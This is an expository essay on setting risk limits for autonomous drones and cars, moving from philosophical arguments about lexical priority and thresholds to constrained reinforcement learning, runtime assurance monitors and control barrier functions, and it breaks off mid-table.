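Lexical priority conflicts with *expected utility theory*, the standard account of rational choice. In this theory, a person gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Martin Smith explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that, under the theory's *continuity* axiom, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then B is exactly as good as a gamble with some probability p of A and probability 1 − p of C.

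Suppose the inspection drone's owner values forty pictures at 40, twenty pictures at 20 and a crash at −1,000, and the drone can go home safely with twenty. Going home and carrying on are equally good when

40p − 1,000(1 − p) = 20

This gives p = 0.981, so the drone should carry on if its risk of crashing is below 1.9%. If a crash were a thousand times worse, it should carry on only if the risk were below 0.002%. As long as a crash is finitely bad, the other twenty pictures are worth some small risk of it.

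Under lexical priority, even the smallest increase in crash risk outweighs any gain in yield. If one plan has a 0.99% risk and a yield of 1, and another has a 1.00% risk and a yield of 1,000, the drone takes the first. An owner who compared expected values would agree only if they counted a crash as a loss of at least about ten million units. The lexical rule would still choose the first plan if the second yielded a billion. Since two plans almost never have exactly the same estimated risk, yield would hardly ever affect the choice, and a drone that is safer in its hangar would stay there.

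Smith doesn't think continuity is obviously true, because many people believe nobody should risk a disaster for a minor benefit, however small the chance. But most of them would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, even though the drive has a tiny chance of killing someone.

Treating a death as infinitely bad leads to even stranger results. In Smith's example, a doctor can treat a dying patient with any of three drugs, which have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. Any positive chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss, so the three drugs are equally bad by this measure. Lexical priority at least favors the safest drug, but it still forbids the drive to the pharmacy.

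### Two acts at 0.8%

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to apply an absolute prohibition when the outcome is uncertain. The first forbids every act that has any chance of breaking the prohibition, which makes nearly everything wrong. The second forbids only acts that are certain to break it, so it almost never applies. The third sets a threshold, say a 1% chance of breaking the prohibition. An act above the threshold is wrong whatever its benefits, but below it the benefits can justify the act.

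Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that thresholds lead to a contradiction. They imagine two skiers, each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can stop each skier only by shooting him. He accepts that he may kill a skier who means to cause the avalanche, but holds that he must never kill one who is unaware of it, and he can't be sure which kind either skier is. With a 1% threshold, the argument has four premises:

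1. An act with enough benefit is permissible if its chance of breaking the prohibition is below 1%.
2. Each shot has an independent 0.8% chance of killing an unaware skier, so each is permissible whether or not the marksman fires the other.
3. If each of two acts is permissible whether or not the agent does the other, doing both is permissible.
4. Firing both shots is also something the marksman can do, and the chance that at least one skier is unaware is 1 − 0.992², or about 1.6%, so doing both is wrong.

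Premises 1 to 3 imply that the pair of shots is permissible, and premise 4 implies that it is wrong. A defender of thresholds has to reject one of these premises.

Rejecting premise 4 means judging each shot separately and never the pair. But if the marksman could hit both skiers with one bullet, the shot would have a 1.6% chance of killing an unaware skier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that it is hard to believe shooting both skiers is permissible with two bullets but not with one.

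This reply is even less plausible for a vehicle, because a flight has no natural divisions. A twenty-minute flight with a 1.6% risk breaks a 1% limit if the programmer treats it as one act, but not if they treat it as two. Jackson and Smith's argument succeeds completely against a limit on each leg of a mission.

Huemer calls premise 3 "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". The words "whether or not" exclude cases like that of a bomb disposal officer who can safely cut either the red wire or the blue one but will set off the bomb if she cuts both. Each cut is permissible only if she doesn't make the other.

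A vehicle's owner can say the same about risk and reject premise 2. If the two flights share a 1% risk budget, flying the first makes the second impermissible, just as someone with £10 can buy either of two £8 books but not both. This seems reasonable for a campaign like Autosub3's, with one owner, a short list of missions and an end date.

### When the series never ends

Huemer anticipated this reply, and his objections are stronger for a fleet than for a single campaign. Even if courts convicted only when the chance that the defendant was innocent was a thousandth of the permitted risk, they would almost certainly convict someone innocent over millions of trials. A limit on the risk of the whole series would therefore rule out criminal justice. Likewise, a delivery company with a 1% limit on its total risk and a 0.001% risk per flight would have to shut down after about 1,005 flights.

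It is also unclear whose acts should count. If everyone's acts count, one company's flight could become wrong because a rival flew yesterday. If only an agent's own acts count, a juror who has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent may need stronger evidence in the next trial than a fellow juror who has not.

The comparison with juries is imperfect because a juror may never learn whether an earlier defendant was innocent, while a drone's operator soon knows whether a flight hurt anyone. Once the first flight has landed safely, the only remaining risk is the second flight's 0.8%. Refusing the second flight means giving up its yield because of a risk that has already passed. Only an owner who has promised a 1% limit for the whole campaign has a reason to refuse.

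An owner can avoid the contradiction by limiting the risk per flying hour at every moment. If two flights each stay below 0.01% per hour, a programmer can count them as one flight or two and they will still meet the limit. But this doesn't limit the total risk, and a fleet flying 10,000 hours at that rate has a 63% chance of at least one accident. The limit can also favour the more dangerous route. It would forbid crossing a motorway for one minute at 0.06% per hour, which adds a risk of 0.001%, but allow an hour's detour at 0.009% per hour, which adds nine times as much.

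### Counting the risk to each person

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008), a reply to Jackson and Smith, applies the threshold separately to each person who might be wronged. The threshold is crossed only if at least one of them faces a chance above 1% of having their rights violated. Each skier faces a 0.8% chance, so the marksman may shoot both, whether with one bullet or two.

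A risk limit for each flight suits a drone that passes over different people each time. It works less well for someone who lives beside the depot. If each flight has a one-in-a-million chance of killing that neighbour, ten flights a day add up to a 0.36% chance over a year. Huemer objected that risks to the same person can accumulate too, as did Jackson and Smith. The owner can answer this objection by limiting each person's total risk over a year. The choice of a year is arbitrary, but a limit per person is better than a limit per flight because a programmer can't get around it by counting one flight as several.

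Huemer's other objection is harder to answer. He imagines a soldier who can end a just war in one of two ways. One has a 10.1% chance of killing a single innocent person. The other is to let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million people. If the rule forbids exposing any one person to more than a 10% risk of death, the soldier has to choose the second option, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk.

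Suppose a safety rule limits each person's risk of death to 0.01%, and a delivery drone can fly over either one farmer, who would face a 0.011% risk, or 10,000 townspeople, who would each face a 0.009% risk. Only the town route meets the limit, but its expected number of deaths is 0.9, compared with 0.00011 on the farm route. A per-person limit therefore can't be the only rule, and the owner also has to count how many people are at risk.

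### Repairs inside decision theory

*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) defends absolutism using ordinary expected utility, by putting a ceiling on the value of lesser goods. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration, saving lives is never worth more than 100, however many lives there are, and killing an innocent person has a value of -1,000. Killing someone for certain is then impermissible no matter how many people it would save, but an act with up to a 10% chance of killing may be permissible. The continuity axiom still holds, and considering two acts together causes no contradiction, because their expected harms add up while their total benefit can't exceed 100.

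For a medical delivery drone, this means that each delivery counts for less than the one before. If the first thousand deliveries are together worth 99, all further deliveries are together worth less than 1, however many there are, and the drone may take at most a 0.1% risk of killing someone to make them all. Patients who fall ill late in the programme might reasonably object that their deliveries count for less just because they come later.

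Another approach keeps lexical priority but ignores very small chances. Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, and Martin Smith both develop versions of it. If the chance of killing someone on the drive to the pharmacy is below the cut-off, the driver can treat it as zero and attend to the headache. But whether a risk falls below the cut-off can depend on how outcomes are divided. If a flight has a 1.6% chance of a crash, made up of 0.8% in each half, a planner that ignores anything below 1% could ignore both halves. Smith proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes instead of improbable ones, but an engineer can't determine abnormality from a failure rate.

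Huemer's own solution gives up absolute priority. If certainly violating a right counts against an act with a finite weight W, then a chance p of violating it counts with weight p × W. This is the soft penalty again, and W can be very large. It avoids every paradox described so far, but it means that enough yield can always justify the risk.

### People who never agreed to the risk

The arguments so far show that an absolute rule is hard to state consistently, but not that it is right to trade a stranger's safety against pictures of a power line. The Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022) quotes the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought of rights as "moral side constraints upon what we may do". A side constraint restricts how people may pursue their goals. On this view, a drone operator can't justify violating a villager's rights by pointing to the mission's yield, or even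 by showing that the violation prevents other people from violating rights elsewhere.

Nozick found it hard to extend this view to risk because he could not see a principled way to decide how much risk violates a person's rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974), he considers whether an act violates a person's rights when its expected harm to that person exceeds some fixed amount. But in the natural-rights tradition, even stealing a penny violates a person's rights, so the fixed amount could be no larger than the harm of losing a penny. If death is a billion times worse than that, any risk of death above one in a billion would violate someone's rights.

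Nozick also considered permitting risky acts if the people responsible compensate either those they harm or everyone they endanger. Paying everyone is fairer but would be enormously expensive to administer. The legal philosopher Charles Fried proposed that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks because each of them gains the same freedom in return. Nozick objected that a child who dies from such a risk never enjoys that freedom. His objection also applies, though less strongly, to someone who lives under a drone route and never orders anything.

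*Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson, 2003) proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A drone that carries vaccines to the villages it flies over could meet this criterion, while one that carries parcels over the same villages to a distant city might not, even if the risk were the same and the benefit greater.

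However, the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* notes that nobody has found a credible way to derive a probability below which a right stops applying, and that it is implausible to draw such a line without considering the benefits. In slides published by KTH, Stockholm's Royal Institute of Technology, Hansson himself refers only to a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risk. Strong enough reasons can override such a right, so somebody has to weigh them.

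That objection refutes the claim that consent supports one fixed number for every flight, but not the narrower point that the owner's profit and the villagers' safety don't belong in the same sum. Benefits to the people at risk can count in favour of the flight, and so can a fair arrangement under which everyone both bears and imposes such risks.

### A vehicle that may be wrong about the risk

A designer may also want a firm limit because they distrust the vehicle's own estimates. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. He gives the example of someone who checks a revolver and says he knows it is unloaded. If another person then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse.

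Suppose a drone calculates a 0.001% risk of hitting someone. If there is a 1% chance that its model is badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 5%, the overall risk is about 0.051%, roughly fifty times the calculated figure. Comparing many routes makes the underestimate worse, because the planner favours routes whose risk it has underestimated.

The strongest reply is that a limit relies on the same risk estimate as a penalty does. A drone that wrongly calculates a risk of 0.001% will treat the action as within a 0.01% limit, just as it would accept a small penalty. And if the designer knows roughly how often the model fails, the drone can raise its estimate to 0.051% to allow for those failures and still weigh risk against yield.

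A designer who distrusts the vehicle's risk estimates has reason to set firm limits only on things the vehicle can measure more reliably than risk, such as its distance from a crowd or its remaining charge. Such a limit can hold even if the risk model fails in a way nobody foresaw. But it will sometimes be wrong, for example when the only safe place to land is closer to people than the limit allows.

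### A rule that nobody can argue away

A fixed rule is easy for an inspector to check, and it doesn't allow a planner or an impatient operator to make exceptions. Each exception may look sensible because it adds little risk and lets the vehicle finish a valuable job. But a hundred exceptions, each with a 0.1% risk of losing the vehicle, add up to a risk of nearly 10%.

One objection to an absolute limit is that some exceptions are justified. Suppose a drone carrying a defibrillator to a dying patient has a 0.11% risk of hurting someone, and the limit is 0.10%. Stopping the drone seems perverse, particularly if the rule is meant to save lives.

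Whether to allow exceptions depends on how well the vehicle can recognise the justified ones. Suppose a justified exception gains 10 units on average and an unjustified one loses 2. If one in ten of the exceptions the vehicle would make is justified, allowing them all loses an average of 0.8 units per exception, so the owner should forbid them. If one in five is justified, allowing them all gains an average of 0.4. Allowing them all breaks even when one in six is justified.

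The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes a *criterion of right*, which determines what an agent ought to do, from a *decision procedure*, a method for choosing. A strict limit can be a good decision procedure for a vehicle with poor judgement, even if the correct criterion involves weighing risk against mission value. The vehicle must then treat the limit as absolute, but its owner, who chose it by comparing its advantages and disadvantages, can change it when the vehicle's judgement improves.

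### The owner's vehicle and other people's lives

When only the owner's vehicle is at stake, the argument from consent doesn't apply, because the same person takes the risk, bears the loss and receives the benefit. No bystanders were at risk when Autosub2 disappeared beneath an ice shelf. Continuity is easy to accept here, because a submersible has a finite value and the owner can usually buy another. A penalty for losing it equal to that value is normally enough, although doubts about the vehicle's estimates may still justify some fixed limits.

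Other people's property falls between the two cases. Nozick observes that someone who learns that a stranger may take his car next month won't spend the month in fear if he is guaranteed full compensation. If the stranger may break his arm instead, he will be afraid even with that guarantee. A drone operator can't easily get permission from every household on a route, so paying for broken roof tiles afterwards is a reasonable substitute if the operator has the money or insurance to pay.

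No payment afterwards can compensate the person who dies. The arguments support a different rule for each kind of loss:

| What the vehicle puts at risk | Has the person affected agreed? | Can money make good the loss? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's vehicle | Yes | Usually | A penalty equal to the loss |
| A stranger's roof or car | No | Mostly | A penalty, with compensation and insurance |
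| A stranger's life | No | No | A yearly limit for each person, plus a penalty for each expected death |

The penalty in the last row covers the drone choosing between the farmer and the town. The town route meets the per-person limit, but a penalty for 0.9 expected deaths would outweigh the value of any ordinary delivery, so the drone stays at home. If it is already in the air with a failing motor and must come down in one of the two places, it should choose the farm, even though this breaks the limit. Such a limit restricts what a vehicle may do for the sake of yield, and is not meant to guide its choice in an emergency where every option endangers someone.

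### Putting a price on small risks to life

A penalty for each expected death requires a figure, which economists usually derive from the risks people accept for money. Suppose 100,000 workers would each accept an extra £50 a year to do a job with an extra one-in-100,000 chance of killing them that year. Together they would accept £5 million for a change that would kill one of them on average. Economists call this £5 million the *value of a statistical life*. The figure applies only to small risks and is not what any of the workers would accept for certain death. Someone who accepts £50 for a one-in-100,000 risk might refuse any sum for an even chance of dying.

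If a drone has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone on each flight, the penalty is 50p. A delivery worth £3 more by air than by road is then worth flying. A fleet making 1,000 such flights a day would kill someone about once every 27 years, and the penalties would come to £182,500 a year. The company could use that sum to judge safety improvements. A parachute that halved the risk would be worth up to about £91,000 a year.

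People who give safety lexical priority over deliveries think no number of parcels can outweigh a life, so they reject any method that trades one against the other. They have to explain why they allow delivery vans, which carry some risk of killing someone. They usually appeal to a threshold or to a cut-off for tiny risks, and both have difficulties.

*Contractualists* judge a rule by whether anyone could reasonably reject it, but they disagree about whether to judge it before or after anyone knows who will die. Beforehand, each person may accept a tiny risk in return for cheap deliveries. But if the objection of the person who dies also counts, it is hard to see how delivering thousands of parcels slightly faster could justify the rule to them.

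Hansson argues that decisions about risk should not rest solely on comparing total risks with total benefits, because the totals conceal who bears the risk and who gains. But he also questions society's habit of spending far more to rescue identified people, such as trapped miners, than to prevent the deaths of people nobody can name in advance. He thinks this difference is hard to defend because the suffering is the same. Here he is closer to the economists, whose method values an unknown person under a flight path the same as anyone else.

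The wage comparison also has a weakness, because workers in dangerous jobs agree to the risk and receive extra pay for it, while the people under the drone do neither. The company can use those workers' wages to calculate how much it should spend on parachutes, but the calculation doesn't replace the consent that made the workers' bargain fair.

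## Can a learned driving policy be trained to keep to a limit?

In the methods described so far, a person writes the vehicle's decision rule or a planner computes it from a model of the risks. A car can also learn to drive by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its reward. The result is a *policy*, usually a neural network, that turns what the car senses into steering and acceleration. Nobody writes the policy by hand, so a designer who wants it to keep to a risk limit has to build the limit into the training.

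### Why a fixed collision penalty goes wrong

The simplest approach is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward each time the vehicle collides. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* that a small penalty may not make the policy cautious, while a large one may stop the vehicle exploring.

Suppose a car gets a reward of 50 for crossing a junction quickly, 40 for waiting for a gap before crossing, and nothing for standing still or colliding. Once it can drive well, it collides on 12% of quick crossings and 2% of crossings after waiting. With a penalty of P per collision, the average reward is 44 − 0.12P for crossing quickly and 39.2 − 0.02P for waiting first, so the car should wait for a gap only if P is above 48.

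At the start of training, though, the car drives badly and might collide on 60% of its attempts. Trying to cross is then worth at most 20 − 0.6P, which is negative if the penalty P is above about 33. Any penalty large enough to make the skilled car wait therefore makes standing still better than trying to cross for the unskilled car, which won't learn to drive if it stands still.

Both failures, crashing and barely moving, occur in simulated driving. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), Li, Yu and colleagues trained a car to cross a junction without traffic lights. The car earned 50 points for arriving and lost 50 for a collision, with smaller rewards for behaviour such as making progress and driving smoothly. Under a standard learning method, 21.1% of test drives ended in a collision or a traffic violation, so the penalty was too weak.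 In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a car trained with one method stayed almost stationary for 9,460 steps, while a car trained with another crashed after 93. These two methods differ in more than the size of a penalty, so comparing them doesn't show that the penalty caused either failure.

### A budget for cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps reward and safety separate. At each step t the car receives a reward r and a cost c, which is often 1 if the car hits something or leaves the road and 0 otherwise. The aim is to

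maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ], subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

Here E is an average over drives, d is the budget, and γ is a number slightly below 1, such as 0.99, that makes later steps count for less. The designer chooses d instead of a penalty.

*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) sets the budget between 0 and 0.1, depending on the traffic and the user's risk preference. A user who prefers more risk gets a looser limit, but the other drivers on the simulated motorway would share that risk without having agreed to it.

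Because γ gives later collisions less weight, a small budget can allow more of them than it seems to. With γ at 0.99, a collision 230 steps into the drive counts as slightly less than 0.1, so a car that always crashed at that point would meet a budget of 0.1. A training program can avoid this by averaging the predicted cost over moments from the whole drive, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) do in *SafeRL-Kit*, a collection of training methods for driving.

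### Adjusting the penalty during training

*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) describes the *Lagrangian method* as the most common way to train a policy under such a budget. It uses a penalty λ per unit of cost and adjusts it as training goes on:

1. Let the car drive for a while and record its average cost.
2. Update the penalty: λ ← max(0, λ + α(cost − d)), where α sets the size of the adjustment.
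3. Change the policy slightly in the direction that increases reward − λ × cost.
4. Repeat.

Ono, Pavone and colleagues searched for a penalty on risk in a similar way, but they computed the best policy from scratch for each penalty. Here the policy changes only a little in each round, so it lags behind changes in the penalty.

Suppose the limit is 5 collisions per 100 drives, α is 1 and λ starts at 10. Suppose also that avoiding one more collision per 100 drives always lowers the reward by 10 units, so each round of training reduces collisions by one per 100 drives for every point λ is above 10, or increases them by one for every point it is below.

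| Round | Collisions per 100 drives | New λ | Effect of training on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 14 | −4 |
| 2 | 5 | 14 | −4 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | +4 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | +4 |
| 6 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

In round 2 the car meets the limit exactly, but λ is still 14 because of the earlier excess, so the car becomes more cautious than necessary. The penalty then falls too far, and the cycle repeats. The first six rounds average 5 collisions, as required, but an engineer who stopped training after round 6 would have a car that has 9 collisions.

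The swings die out if avoiding each further collision reduces reward by more than avoiding the previous one did, and if α is small enough. In SafeRL-Kit, Zhang and colleagues set the step size for λ to one thirtieth of the policy's. They still saw oscillation, and found that larger steps could badly damage performance.

A large λ also magnifies every change to the policy, which can make training unstable. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids using λ. In this paper, a car has to follow a planned path without hitting anything. The method sets an allowance z for the car's total tracking error, then trains the car to minimise the larger of its worst safety violation and its total tracking error minus z. If the larger value is zero or less, the car is safe and its total tracking error is within z. The program then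 searches for the smallest z that meets this condition.

Yang and colleagues trained the policy in simulation and tested it in six scenarios with a real vehicle connected to a simulation. It stayed safe in all six, while one Lagrangian method was unsafe in four and another in two. However, they used a single random seed for training and assumed perfect communication between vehicles. The test was also small. A method that failed in one scenario in five would still have a 26% chance of passing all six.

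### What an average allows

Even if training settles exactly at the limit, rare disasters can still happen, because the limit applies to an average over many drives. The table compares three invented cars, with the damage on each drive as the cost.

| Car | Damage | Average per drive | Drives with damage above 5 | Average over the worst 5% of drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 on every drive | 1 | 0% | 1 |
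| B | 10 on one drive in 10 | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| C | 1,000 on one drive in 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 20 |

All three cars meet a limit of 1 on average damage. Under a chance constraint that allows damage above 5 on at most 1% of drives, car B fails but car C passes, although car C's accidents are a hundred times worse than car B's. Only car A passes if the average damage over the worst 5% of drives, called the *conditional value at risk*, has to be 5 or less.

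A tail limit is harder to train with, because the car can learn only from the rare disasters that occur in training. In 1,000 practice drives, there is a 37% chance that car C has no accident. The score for each drive also has to measure how bad any accident is. If the score is 1 for a drive with a crash and 0 for a drive without one, a tail limit adds nothing. For example, if 1% of drives end in a crash, the average score over the worst 5% is 0.2, and halving the crash rate halves that average.

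A limit on average risk can also allow higher risk in some situations when others are safer, as it did for the drone that could accept a 4% risk in wind because it faced none in calm air. A *state-wise* constraint limits the predicted future cost from every situation the car reaches.

A crash can become unavoidable well before it happens, so limiting only the cost of the next step would be too late. A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds to stop, or 25 steps at ten decisions a second. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the predicted cost over a longer period, and estimate that their limit of 0.1 covers at least 100 steps. The feasible actor-critic method enforces such limits by training a second neural network to set a different λ for each situation. It excludes situations in which no policy could meet the limit, such as when a child steps out a metre ahead of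 the car.

A state-wise limit still doesn't cap the total risk of a drive. With γ at 0.99, a car that has an unsafe step 0.1% of the time has a predicted future cost of about 0.1 in every situation. It meets the limit throughout, yet averages one unsafe step per 1,000-step drive. A risk budget that resets on every leg has the same problem.

### Penalties, corrections and a second policy

An exact penalty applies only to predicted cost above the limit, and it avoids the oscillation because its weight is fixed. In SafeRL-Kit, Zhang and colleagues used a weight of 5 and found that a lower weight could leave the cost too high, while a higher one made almost no difference.

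Jiang, Mai and colleagues show in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* why a smaller penalty can work if it applies only to violations. In their example, one route has a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, another has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3, and the cost limit is 4. A Lagrangian penalty subtracts λ times the cost from the reward of both routes, so λ has to exceed 2.5 before the second route scores higher. If only the route that breaks the limit is penalised, λ only has to exceed 1. The car has to keep track of its cost so far to apply this rule.

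A penalty that starts at the limit gives the car no reason to keep a margin. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey add a small bonus for staying below the limit in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. If the cost is x below the limit, the bonus is α(1 − exp(−x/α)), where α here is the largest possible bonus. With α at 0.5, a margin of 0.5 earns 0.32 and a huge margin earns at most 0.5, so the car gains little from extreme caution. In a simulated driving test, their method earned rewards similar to those of other methods, but they didn't report safety separately.

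A *safety layer* corrects each action before the car takes it. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², and a simple model predicts a cost of 0.05 + 0.1a for an acceleration of a. If the limit is 0.15, the layer reduces the acceleration to 1 m/s², the closest permitted value. The car trains with the layer in place, though engineers can also add similar devices to a finished policy. The usual version uses a straight-line approximation of the cost and looks only one step ahead, so it can miss dangers that take longer to develop.

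The layer works better if the policy has also learned to keep to the limit. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit. The robot broke the limit on 5% of steps with an exact penalty alone, 39% with corrections alone, and 0.6% with both.

A *recovery policy* is a second learned policy, trained only to avoid danger. It takes over when the predicted risk passes a threshold, much as the lunar rover switches to its route back to safety. But if the two policies conflict, the vehicle can get stuck at the edge of the safe region.

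### How the methods compare

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods in the MetaDrive driving simulator, with twice the usual traffic. They trained each method five times, for a million steps per run. A step counted as unsafe if the car hit something or left the road, but the drive could continue afterwards.

| Method | Reached the destination | Unsafe steps per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | 73% | 12.9 |
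| Recovery policy | 78% | 14.2 |
| Lagrangian | 74% | 9.2 |
| State-wise Lagrangian (feasible actor-critic) | 68% | 3.3 |
| Exact penalty | 73% | 4.3 |

The state-wise and exact-penalty methods were clearly safer than the safety layer and the recovery policy. The Lagrangian result and most of the success rates varied too much between training runs to rank precisely.

None of the methods in the later study by Zhang and colleagues appears to have kept to its limit when driving. A limit of 0.1 corresponds to unsafe behaviour on about 0.1% of steps, but the best method was unsafe on 0.66%. Even the safest methods had about 13,000 unsafe steps during the million training steps, so nobody could train a car this way on a public road.

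Li, Yu and colleagues ran a more recent comparison, also entirely in simulation. They trained each method three times and tested it at the junction without traffic lights. A frozen drive is one that ran out of time because the car made too little progress.

| Method | Success | Frozen | Collision or traffic violation | Collision or violation, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty only | 75.4% | 3.5% | 21.1% | 35.3% |
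| Safety layer | 77.3% | 0.2% | 22.5% | 36.1% |
| Recovery policy | 43.0% | 42.0% | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| Lagrangian | 74.5% | 13.1% | 12.4% | 23.1% |
| State-wise Lagrangian | 64.4% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 22.3% |
| Exact penalty plus corrections | 88.5% | 0.0% | 11.5% | 16.5% |
| Li, Yu and colleagues' method | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 7.9% |

In ordinary traffic, the Lagrangian method reduced collisions and violations by about nine percentage points compared with a fixed penalty, but it increased the share of drives in which the car froze by about ten points, and the car reached its destination no more often. The recovery policy froze on 42% of drives, although in MetaDrive it had the best success rate and the most unsafe steps. The same kind of method can therefore be too cautious in one setting and take too many risks in another.

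A car that hardly moves can also look safe because it has little opportunity to crash. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) warns that cost rises with distance travelled in its simulated racing task, so a policy with a lower cost is not necessarily safer.

The new method did best, but it had the advantage of an explicit model of how vehicles move, while most of the others have to learn what is dangerous from experience. It also trains the car to maximise its average result over the worst quarter of outcomes. Even so, about one drive in 22 ended in a collision or a traffic violation.

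### What a guarantee has to assume

No method here guarantees that a car will keep to its limit on a real road. A large enough penalty provably produces a policy that meets the limit if training finds the best policy. But a neural network trained on a sample of drives may not be the best policy, and its predictions of cost may be wrong.

A *control barrier function* gives a stronger guarantee. It measures the car's safety margin and limits how fast the margin can shrink. If the margin may fall by at most 10% per step, a margin of 100 can fall to 90 and then 81, but never below zero. The car stays safe as long as it starts safe, always has an action that stays within this limit, and has a model that predicts the next margin correctly.

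Li, Yu and colleagues use a barrier function to correct the policy's actions. Their model assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity, and they train a network to correct the model's errors. They also relax the barrier condition slightly, except in roughly the 5% of cases where the policy is most uncertain. This helps the car make progress but gives up the strict guarantee.

The assumption about other vehicles matters a lot when turning across traffic. Suppose a car needs four seconds to clear the junction, and an oncoming car is 50 metres away, travelling at 10 metres per second. At constant speed, the oncoming car arrives after five seconds, so the turn looks safe. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it arrives after 3.7 seconds, while the turning car is still in its way.

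The designer could assume that any oncoming car might accelerate at 2 m/s². The turning car would then need a gap of 56 metres instead of 40. With 30 cars per kilometre spaced at random, the share of gaps that are long enough would fall from 30% to 19%, so the car would wait longer and might freeze more often.

Similar assumptions apply to the car's own brakes and sensors. Li, Yuan and colleagues note that *shielding*, which blocks unsafe actions during training, assumes a fully known environment. Zhang and colleagues say that avoiding every violation during training likewise depends on a known model of the vehicle's motion or a carefully designed measure of danger. If the assumption is false on the real road, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, an oncoming car that accelerates at 3 m/s² can still hit a car that waited for a 56-metre gap.

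## How do vetoes work on board, and when is stopping itself dangerous?

A designer who can't prove that a learned policy stays within its limit can put a simpler device between the policy and the controls. The policy still chooses actions, but the device replaces any that would leave the vehicle with no way to reach safety. This veto works only if the vehicle has somewhere safe to go.

### A planner, a monitor and a backup

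*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual design. A primary controller, which can be a planner, a neural network or a human pilot, pursues the mission. A monitor checks the vehicle's state and the primary controller's commands. A backup controller performs one simple manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt, and takes over when the monitor triggers it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an early version, the Simplex architecture, which paired a high-performance controller with a simpler one that engineers had already verified.

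The design is attractive mainly because the safety proof covers only the monitor and the backup, so engineers can replace the planner without repeating the proof. Proving a complicated planner safe by testing is close to impossible. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if it happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that a planner meets that standard, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure.

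The monitor runs the same check many times a second:

1. Predict where the vehicle will be at the next check if it obeys the planner's command.
2. Predict what would happen if the backup took over from there.
3. If the backup would still work, let the command through. If it wouldn't, start the backup now.

The vehicle stays safe because the last command to pass the check left the backup a safe manoeuvre. Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a wall, can brake at 8 m/s² and checks ten times a second. It needs 25 metres to stop and covers 2 metres between checks, so the monitor lets it carry on until it is 27 metres from the wall.

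Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the *constraint set*, the states that break no rule now, from the *safe set*, the states in which the vehicle can keep obeying the rules forever. A car heading at 100 miles an hour for a wall two feet away is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it would need about 410 feet to stop.

A monitor that waits until the last moment to intervene depends entirely on its model of the backup. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 40 metres to stop. If it starts braking 27 metres from the wall, it hits the wall at about 11 m/s.

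### Control barrier functions

A monitor that switches straight from the planner to full braking makes the ride rough. A control barrier function, which limits how fast a safety margin can shrink, lets the vehicle slow gradually instead.

The margin is a function h(x) of the vehicle's state x. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) calls a set safe if a vehicle that starts inside it never leaves. To ensure this, the controller allows only commands for which

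dh/dt ≥ −α·h

Here α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, so it never reaches zero.

Suppose a drone has to stay 5 metres from a wall and can brake at 3 m/s². At first sight, its margin is simply its distance from the wall minus 5. But with α at 0.5 per second, a drone 25 metres away could then approach at 10 m/s and would soon have to brake at 5 m/s², which it can't do. The margin has to include the stopping distance. If d is the distance to the wall and v the speed towards it,

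h = d − 5 − v²/6

Full braking now keeps h constant, so a drone inside the safe set always has at least one permitted command. The limits at 10 m/s are as follows.

| Distance from the wall | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 28.3 m | 1.25 m/s² |
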